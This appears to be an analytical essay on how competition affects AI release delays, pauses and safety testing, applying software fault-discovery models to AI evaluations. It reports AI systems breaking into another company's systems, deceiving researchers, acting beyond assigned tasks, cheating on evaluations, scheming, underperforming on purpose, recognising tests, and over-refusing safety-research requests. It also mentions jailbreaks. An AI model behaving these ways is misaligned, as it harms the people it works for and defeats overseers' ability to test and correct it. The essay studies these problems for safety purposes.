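| Sale of Anthropic's two most advanced models | US government's worry about a way round the safeguards | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | US government's security concerns | Not known |
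| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | Break-in at Hugging Face | Not known |
| Anthropic's riskier training | Three incidents with its own agents | Several weeks in summer |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra following in November |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Filters against misuse not good enough | Until the filters improve |
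| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, November to January |

### Four months with Mythos

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei was answering a critic, and outsiders can't check what an earlier release would have earned.

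Rivals evidently kept developing their models during the delay. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the ability. The delay therefore gave defenders a useful head start, but a much longer delay would have helped less and less as other developers caught up.

The Next Web noted that Anthropic released a version of Mythos four days before it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing doesn't explain why the delay began. It may have influenced when the delay ended, but the new safeguards could also have happened to be ready in the same month.

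### The summer pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company concluded that sealed environments alone could not contain such models, and it now monitors all internal uses where a model has access to tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives a second reason for caution: "preliminary evidence" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in the company's safety framework.

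Astra went on sale 16 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response and went ahead with the release.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, which fits Constellation Research's remark that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases.

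Anthropic had also paused some work. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills after three incidents, and had briefly stopped its own tests. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features.

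Neither company seems to have been copying the other, since each had its own incidents to deal with. But as in the company version of Austin's game, each company loses less by waiting when they share a cause of delay.

The pauses at both companies included testing, which leaves less time for testing afterwards if the release date doesn't move. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

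### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

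OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, and the fault seems to have come with that improvement. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that gives up less easily is more useful, but it may also be less likely to stop when it meets an access restriction.

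This is probably the best single case against a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI found a problem in testing before release and acted on it, unlike Microsoft with its rude chatbot in India. OpenAI did so even though it had reason to hurry, because GPT-6 Astra had ranked below Anthropic's best model only weeks earlier on the index that Willison cited.

Several facts limit how much can be inferred from the cancellation. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, so it had plenty of new products to sell. Another incident would also have been unusually damaging after the Hugging Face break-in. The announcement was politically useful because it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, though OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

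GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *AI #195* (2026). If it counts as the repaired version of the same product, customers waited about a month longer than planned.

### Six weeks before training

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

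Anthropic had separately paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That pause keeps finished models from customers, while the six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet built. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the two as one decision.

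Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

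That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, presumably mainly because research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost time. Both claims could be right, since a company can lose customers for six weeks without the date when someone builds a dangerous model changing much.

Postponing dangerous capabilities was not Anthropic's main reason for the delay. If six weeks of work stops a thief from copying the weights, it will be worth far more than three days. The forecast doesn't show how much the extra time improves safety, and Anthropic's description of its progress in January will be hard to check.

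One reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether the announcement might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, replied in effect that the delay was only one of several sacrifices Anthropic was making. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A company is unlikely to do that just to disguise a gap in its schedule, but the transfers don't show that the delay itself was a sacrifice.

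### Can only a leader afford to wait?

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Austin's game treats lateness as a loss if a rival is on time, but investors apparently didn't see this delay as a loss. They may have valued the lower risk of a scandal, or taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was comfortably ahead. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly because rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated all weekend.

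The record of delays fits a race like Armstrong's quite well if only companies with a comfortable lead delay their models. Mythos fits this pattern because Anthropic had a lead of several months. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits it less well.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a race to the top. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Small and visible practices could plausibly spread this way. Slowing down is harder to spread, because a rival that does it loses market share as well as having to make an effort. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

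Critics doubt that the benefit outweighs the extra speed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI lists $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, among other things (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei calls these ordinary business and points to costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that outside considerations sometimes force its decisions in ways the public can't see. That seems fair, so readers can't tell from a list of delays how many a company chose freely.

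### Withheld from customers, used by staff

A company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. So withholding a model for four months doesn't necessarily slow the company's research by four months. It might also widen the gap between what the company can do and what outsiders know it can do.

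Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. This gives testers time to examine the model before it influences its successors, which partly addresses Hobbhahn's point that harm can begin before release.

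The AI Futures Project expects this short wait to slow AI development more than the longer delay to pretraining. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, the median delay in the group's model would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. The wait applies to every new generation, and each late generation delays the next, whereas a single six-week delay isn't repeated. Anthropic has called the wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

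### Promises with an exception for rivals

Safety frameworks are supposed to settle in advance when a company must delay or withhold a model. Anthropic (2024) explained that under its Responsible Scaling Policy, "reaching certain Capability Thresholds requires us to upgrade our safeguards". But the policy at that time also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

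The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

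Both clauses rest on the argument that a second unsafe model adds little risk once the first is available. This argument is strongest for misuse, because a criminal will pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards on another model prevent few crimes. It is weak for misalignment, because a second model that breaks out of its test environment can do damage of its own.

These clauses also let one careless company affect all the others. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 34 percent (1 − 0.9^4). With eight rivals, it is 57 percent. The conditions in OpenAI's clause are meant to prevent a slide to the lowest standard, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

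Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its policy. Calvin says this version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. The Next Web says Anthropic weakened a safety pledge so that it could keep pace with competitors. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objects to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally.

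Anthropic then held back Mythos for months and later delayed its next training run, even though it had dropped the promise. This supports Amodei's view that a company can be careful without a rigid rule. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. With a smaller lead or a less patient chief executive, Anthropic could choose not to delay without breaking its policy.

### When the government sets the date

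In June 2026, the US government began to influence release dates. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. METR had about that long with GPT-5. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

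On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two days earlier, someone had published a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said that the technique had produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities" and sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate. The models became available again on 1 July.

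Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI initially limited the release as requested. Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

A fixed period of government access would delay every US company equally, but a forced withdrawal affects only one. For 19 days, Anthropic could not sell its best models while its rivals could. The threat of a forced withdrawal gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but only if they can tell what the government will object to. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of the government's AI testing framework.

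Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases and training, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them.

### A wait for everyone

Dearnaley gives a simple argument against stopping alone. Imagine that a careful company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if it stays in front, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. Stopping would then make things worse unless it persuaded others to stop. Suppose the chance rises to 95 percent if everyone slows down, and let q be the probability that rivals follow:

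chance of a good outcome after stopping = 0.95q + 0.6(1 − q)

This is above 80 percent only if q is above about 57 percent. But almost any company can think of itself as the careful one, and several could use the same argument to justify racing each other.

A law could remove much of the doubt about whether rivals would follow. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. It stresses that these medians are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement. As Amodei words the proposal, a company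 might avoid the wait by giving its own researchers many small improvements, none of them significant by itself.

Amodei also favours blocking the training or use of new models until their safeguards have caught up with their abilities, because companies would then profit from safety progress. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, the kind of common rule that Gan modelled. They also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks a pause in development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

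At the end of November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help judge when a model reaches a limit. It has not yet said where the first limit should be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

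## What does less time do to the safety evaluation of an AI model?

A waiting period makes a model safer only if testers find something in the extra days and somebody fixes it. Software engineers often estimate how much more they would find with a curve that Goel and Okumoto proposed. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the reasoning behind it. Suppose a product starts with a faults and testers have found m of them by day t. If every remaining fault has the same small chance b of turning up each day, testers find new ones at the rate:

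dm/dt = b(a − m)

Starting from zero, this gives:

faults found by day t = a(1 − e^(−bt))

If a = 40 and b = 0.05, testers would find about 12 faults in 7 days and 38 in 60 days. These numbers, like all the others used with the curve below, are illustrative. Testers would find the most faults in the first week and, on average, less than one in the ninth. But cutting the window from 60 days to 7 would raise the number of remaining faults from about 2 to 28.

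If five times the testing effort runs in parallel, b rises to 0.25 and testers find 33 faults in 7 days, as many as the original team would find in 35. Only total effort matters on this curve, which fits the earlier finding that several hurried testers can together outperform one unhurried tester. This result also supports OpenAI's argument that automation can make up for less testing time.

The curve depends on generous assumptions, which *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists as a constant discovery rate for every fault and instant, perfect repairs. Real faults differ in how hard they are to find. If 5 of the 40 were ten times harder to find than the rest, 60 days of testing would uncover 33 of the 35 ordinary faults but only about one of the hard ones. By then the testers would be finding few new faults and might think they had nearly finished.

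Nobody knows a or b in advance either. Teams estimate them from the faults found so far, and the estimates depend on the model they choose. According to *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019), researchers have proposed hundreds of models, which makes choosing one harder. The curve is therefore more useful for seeing what a deadline changes than for forecasting how many faults a particular product has left.

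### The cheapest day to release

Goel and Okumoto also used the curve to choose a release date. Let c1 be the cost of a fault fixed before release, c2 the cost of one fixed afterwards, and c3 the cost of another day of testing. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) notes that c3 can include the cost of delivering late, and this is how a race enters the calculation. The total cost of releasing on day T is:

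cost = c1 × faults found + c2 × faults left + c3 × T

Another day of testing finds about abe^(−bT) faults and saves c2 − c1 on each. Testing stops paying for itself when that saving has fallen to c3:

(c2 − c1)abe^(−bT) = c3

Solving for T gives the cheapest release date:

T* = (1/b) ln((c2 − c1)ab/c3)

Let c2 − c1 = 1. If each day of delay costs 0.1, the cheapest release date is day 60, with 2 undiscovered faults. If a rival's progress raises the cost of delay to 0.4 per day, the cheapest date moves to day 32, with 8 undiscovered faults. The company releases earlier because delay costs more, not because anyone has panicked or taken a shortcut. If each day of delay cost 2 or more, the company would save money by not testing at all.

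On the cheapest date, the number of faults left is:

faults left = c3 / ((c2 − c1)b)

The number of faults left at release does not depend on how many the product started with. If it started with 400 instead of 40, the company would test for 46 more days and release it with the same number left. The number left does depend heavily on the discovery rate b. With a delay cost of 0.4, five times the testing effort moves the cheapest release date from day 32, with 8 faults left, to day 13, with fewer than 2, though this ignores the cost of the extra testers. A company in a race therefore has a selfish reason to invest in faster testing.

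So far, c2 includes only what the company pays. Suppose each escaped fault also costs other people 4. Counting their losses moves the best release date from day 60 to day 92 if a day's delay costs 0.1, and from day 32 to day 64 if it costs 0.4. In both cases, a company that counts only its own costs releases 32 days too early.

A race can widen this gap between the best release date for the company and the best date for society, because much of the business a late company loses goes to a rival, and customers who switch still get a product. If a day's delay costs the company 0.4 but costs society only 0.1, the company releases on day 32 with 8 faults left, while the best date for society would be day 92, with 0.4 faults left. Making companies pay for the harm would raise c2 and close part of the gap, but it wouldn't change the part that comes from losing customers to rivals.

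### Which parts of an evaluation shrink?

The curve treats testing as one activity, but a safety evaluation has several parts, and a deadline affects some much more than others.

Automated benchmarks are the easiest part of a safety evaluation to speed up. For example, OpenAI tested whether o3 refused forbidden requests by running fixed sets of prompts and having an automatic grader mark the answers.

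Interpreting the scores can take longer. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As it had for Mythos Preview, METR tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

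Red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour or defeat a model's safeguards, is the part most like the discovery curve. It is a search that more experts can join at once, and it can succeed quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a wide range of requests. Finding nothing in six hours would have been much weaker evidence that the safeguards worked.

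Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, is harder to rush. Testers usually run the model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. They then have to find out whether each failure comes from the model or their setup. METR tested o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds, and expected more effort to produce higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*).

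METR's account of testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, shows what this effort involves. Its staff read through many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Removing these raised the estimated length of task the model could complete from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also tried two other scaffolds, but couldn't complete an exact comparison with its usual one. It didn't think any of this affected its conclusion that the risk was low, and it was probably right, because the model was far below the danger level. A 28 percent difference could matter for a model close to a threshold.

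Studies with human participants measure how much a model helps people do something. Benchmarks are a poor substitute. METR found that AI tools in early 2025 gave experienced developers little or no gain in productivity, even though models could by then do many hour-long tasks on its benchmark. A company can recruit more participants, but it can't make them finish a two-week task in two days. If it has little time for evaluation, it is therefore likely to skip these studies or run them on an older model. They would be especially useful when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

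Testers can't check a fix until it has been made, so rounds of testing and repair have to happen one after another. If each round of finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix takes ten days, a 60-day window has room for six rounds and a 7-day window has room for none, however many testers the company hires. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes several such rounds, in which the two governments' testers tried successive versions of its misuse filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

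The institute that found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking.

Outside review of a company's reasoning often comes last, and there may not be time for it before the release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work is dated 11 February. METR (2026) published its review of the report on 12 March, five weeks after the release. By then, Anthropic had given METR a revised version. Customers were using the model while METR and Anthropic were still improving the argument that it was safe.

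### What outside testers had time for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) surveys how companies give outsiders access to their models. Some testers get no access before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 business days. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again, which helps them avoid both missing a danger and exaggerating one. However, longer access takes up the time of company staff, who have to supervise it, and may interfere with the release schedule.

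| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | Preliminary tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Apollo found signs of deliberate underperformance |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days of tests | No sabotage found in a narrow set of scenarios |
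| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before | No formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Sept 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Preliminary, mainly from Anthropic's information |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sept 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Preliminary, with five tasks |

Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 shows that the time testers need can change from one model to the next. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial new experiments. Developing these would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In their summary in the system card, Apollo and Anthropic warn readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

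The UK institute got further in three working days by asking a narrower question, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, but warned that its tests covered only a few scenarios and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. The result is useful, but the short time limited it to one kind of misbehaviour.

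Testers sometimes lack hard enough tasks rather than time with a model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities but, as with Mythos Preview, METR needed harder tasks. Such tasks take a long time to write, but METR could write them before the model arrives.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again combined its own tests with other evidence. Relying on the company's results saves a lot of time, but the tester's conclusion can't be more reliable than the information the company supplies.

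The UK institute reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable US organisations did have access, and that Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why. A shortage of time would not obviously explain why only the British testers missed out.

Testers can start earlier if they accept a checkpoint, an unfinished version of the model, but the model may then change. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied (Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). With Anthropic's permission, it later compared this version with the released model, which schemed, or covertly pursued its own goals, significantly less often (Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*). The early test therefore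 overstated the danger of the released model. An early test can also understate the danger if later training adds a fault. For Opus 4.6, the UK institute later confirmed that its findings seemed to apply to the final model, and a quick check like that makes early access much more valuable.

The table shows no steady decline in access time. METR had one week for GPT-4.5, four weeks for GPT-5, and two weeks for the Claude models of September 2026. Those two weeks are half of what the European code of practice describes as appropriate in most cases. Short windows date back to at least 2024, when the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls a limited period of access.

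But the same amount of testing time may reveal less each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If faults became half as easy to find, 60 days of testing would reveal 31 faults instead of 38 on the illustrative curve.

Evaluators can avoid release deadlines by testing models on a separate schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month assessment. METR thinks repeating such reviews is a much more promising way to assess misalignment than testing one model at its public launch (METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026)). A launch date can't shorten a review like this, and the review covers models that staff use before customers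 do.

Competition can limit what the public learns from a test even when the testers have deep access and enough time. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers move faster.

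OpenAI added an earlier deadline for GPT-6 Astra by requiring an alignment evaluation that could block the model before staff used it (OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). This addresses harm that begins before release, though staff who want a better model may be as impatient as customers.

### Where AI models differ from software

Counting faults, as software researchers do, doesn't work well for AI models. A faulty line of code usually fails in the same way whenever the same conditions arise, but a fault in a model is more often a tendency, and its measured strength depends on the test. Earlier Claude models, for example, refused about 60 percent of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research in Anthropic's tests. After Anthropic tried to correct this, Opus 4.6 refused 14 percent, though it refused 26 percent on the UK institute's own tasks.

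Testers can estimate a rate instead, but rare behaviour needs many trials. If a model does something in a share r of conversations, the number of independent trials needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is:

trials ≈ 3/r

Testing for a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 conversations takes 3,000 trials, and one that appears once in a million takes 3 million. Computers can run that many if an automatic grader can recognise the behaviour.

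A popular product can have many incidents even if its failure rate is low. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that a new training method reduced covert actions by o3 from 13 to 0.4 percent in tests, but rare serious failures remained. If a model acts covertly 30 times less often but does 30 times as many tasks, the number of incidents stays about the same. The tests were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

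Repairs can also fail, which the discovery curve does not account for. Suppose one repair in five fails and nobody notices. A 60-day window then leaves about 10 faults instead of 2, and a 7-day window leaves 31 instead of 28. After 60 days, most of the remaining faults are ones the company believes it has fixed. A team with a long window should therefore spend the last part of it retesting repairs rather than looking for new faults.

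Training might even hide a fault, so fewer failures in the same tests may be less reassuring for an AI model than for ordinary software. Apollo reported in July 2026 that the kind of reinforcement learning companies use on their products makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour could then become rarer without the model becoming any more trustworthy. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could detect such things, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less.

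Models may also recognise tests. When the UK institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations, one from a test and one from real use, the model picked out the test 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the discovery rate for its worst faults could be close to zero. Another month of the same tests would then reveal little. More realistic tests might reveal more, but someone would have to build them first.

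A fault that escapes testing costs more when the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies. On the illustrative curve, making c2 − c1 ten times as large lengthens the lowest-cost testing window by 46 days. That affects the company's decision only if the company bears the cost. METR tested DeepSeek's models, and later Alibaba's Qwen models, without either company's involvement (METR's *Evaluation reports*). Outsiders can test any downloadable model this way for as long as they like, but their findings come too late to stop the release.

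AI can do some of the testing, which is the difference most favourable to fast releases. For GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025)). Anthropic uses older Claude models to judge the behaviour of new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. Anthropic checked for favouritism and found that its judge, Opus 4.5, gave transcripts less than 0.2 extra points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but two similar models could still overlook the same problem.

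Some of the work can still go only as fast as a person can read. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that simple automatic measures of scheming produce errors that show up only when a person reads what the model did. The comparison with software therefore holds best for searches that can be divided among more testers and for repairs that somebody has to check. It is weakest where a model can recognise the test, because the quality of the test then matters more than the number of days available.

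### Five predictions

If the software findings carry over to AI models, researchers should observe the following:

1. **Later tests show higher abilities, especially for models that had short testing windows.** Students with less time for database queries could not work any faster, and elicitation is similar work. To check this, testers could return to a released model with better scaffolds but the same tasks. The prediction is wrong if scores don't rise, or rise just as much for models that had long windows.
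2. **Hurried companies keep the same list of tests but do less work on each.** Structural biologists who imagined a likely rival expected to save a lot of time but skip few checks. The prediction is wrong if whole categories of tests vanish from the system cards of hurried models, or if the hours of work per test stay the same.
3. **Safeguards changed in the last days before release fail more often than those changed earlier.** In the Lucent project, faulty repairs caused a much larger share of the defects that reached customers than of defects overall. The prediction is wrong if late changes hold up equally well when outsiders test them. That could happen at a company with strict release managers, since Mozilla's most urgent patches did no worse than its other uplifted ones.
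4. **For the same total hours, many testers in a short window find nearly as many jailbreaks as a few testers in a long one, but leave more repairs unchecked.** This follows from the experiment with hurried testers and from the fact that repairs have to happen in order. The prediction is wrong if the short window turns up far fewer jailbreaks, or if testers manage to check as many repairs.
5. **Frequent releases don't let more faults through if each model gets the same testing for the amount that has changed.** Firefox had about as many bugs per day after its switch to six-week cycles. The prediction is wrong if faults become more common as releases become more frequent, even though the testing has kept pace.

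The first prediction is the easiest to check, because outsiders can test a released model without the company's help and compare the results with the scores published at launch. Checking the others would require companies to disclose when testing began, how many hours people spent on it and when the safeguards last changed.

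## Why is the effect of pressure hard to measure?

Most of these predictions are hard to check, and company secrecy is only part of the reason. Software researchers have had far better data than AI researchers, but they still disagree about how to define pressure, which projects to compare and which defects to count. Each of these choices can make pressure look more or less harmful than it is.

### What researchers mean by pressure

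Kuutila and colleagues found studies that measured pressure by schedule cuts, how rushed people felt, uneven workloads or changes in skin conductance. A team can be under pressure by one of these measures but not by another. Engineers with a generous schedule may feel rushed because their manager keeps asking for updates, while engineers with six weeks to do ten weeks' work may not feel rushed until the fifth week.

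The method that seems most objective, comparing the deadline with the team's own estimate, works only if the estimate is honest. At a company that Jemielniak studied, some engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and customers wanted. If a team offers the short schedule it thinks its manager wants, and the manager accepts it, the measured pressure is zero. Suppose pressure increases defects from 100 to 140 per project, but half of the projects recorded as unpressured were rushed in this way. The projects recorded as unpressured would average 120 defects, and the measured increase would be 17 percent instead of 40. Padded estimates also shrink the measured effect, because a team that asks for twice the time it needs and gets half of what it asked for is recorded as pressured but isn't rushed.

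Ratings of deadline pressure probably exaggerate its harm. Banker and Kemerer asked project leaders whether deadline pressure was higher than average, and a leader who answers after a project has gone badly may remember it as more rushed than it was. Some researchers look for signs of pressure in the wording of bug reports, but people use more agitated language about severe faults. This method could therefore link pressure with severe faults even if nobody had been in a hurry.

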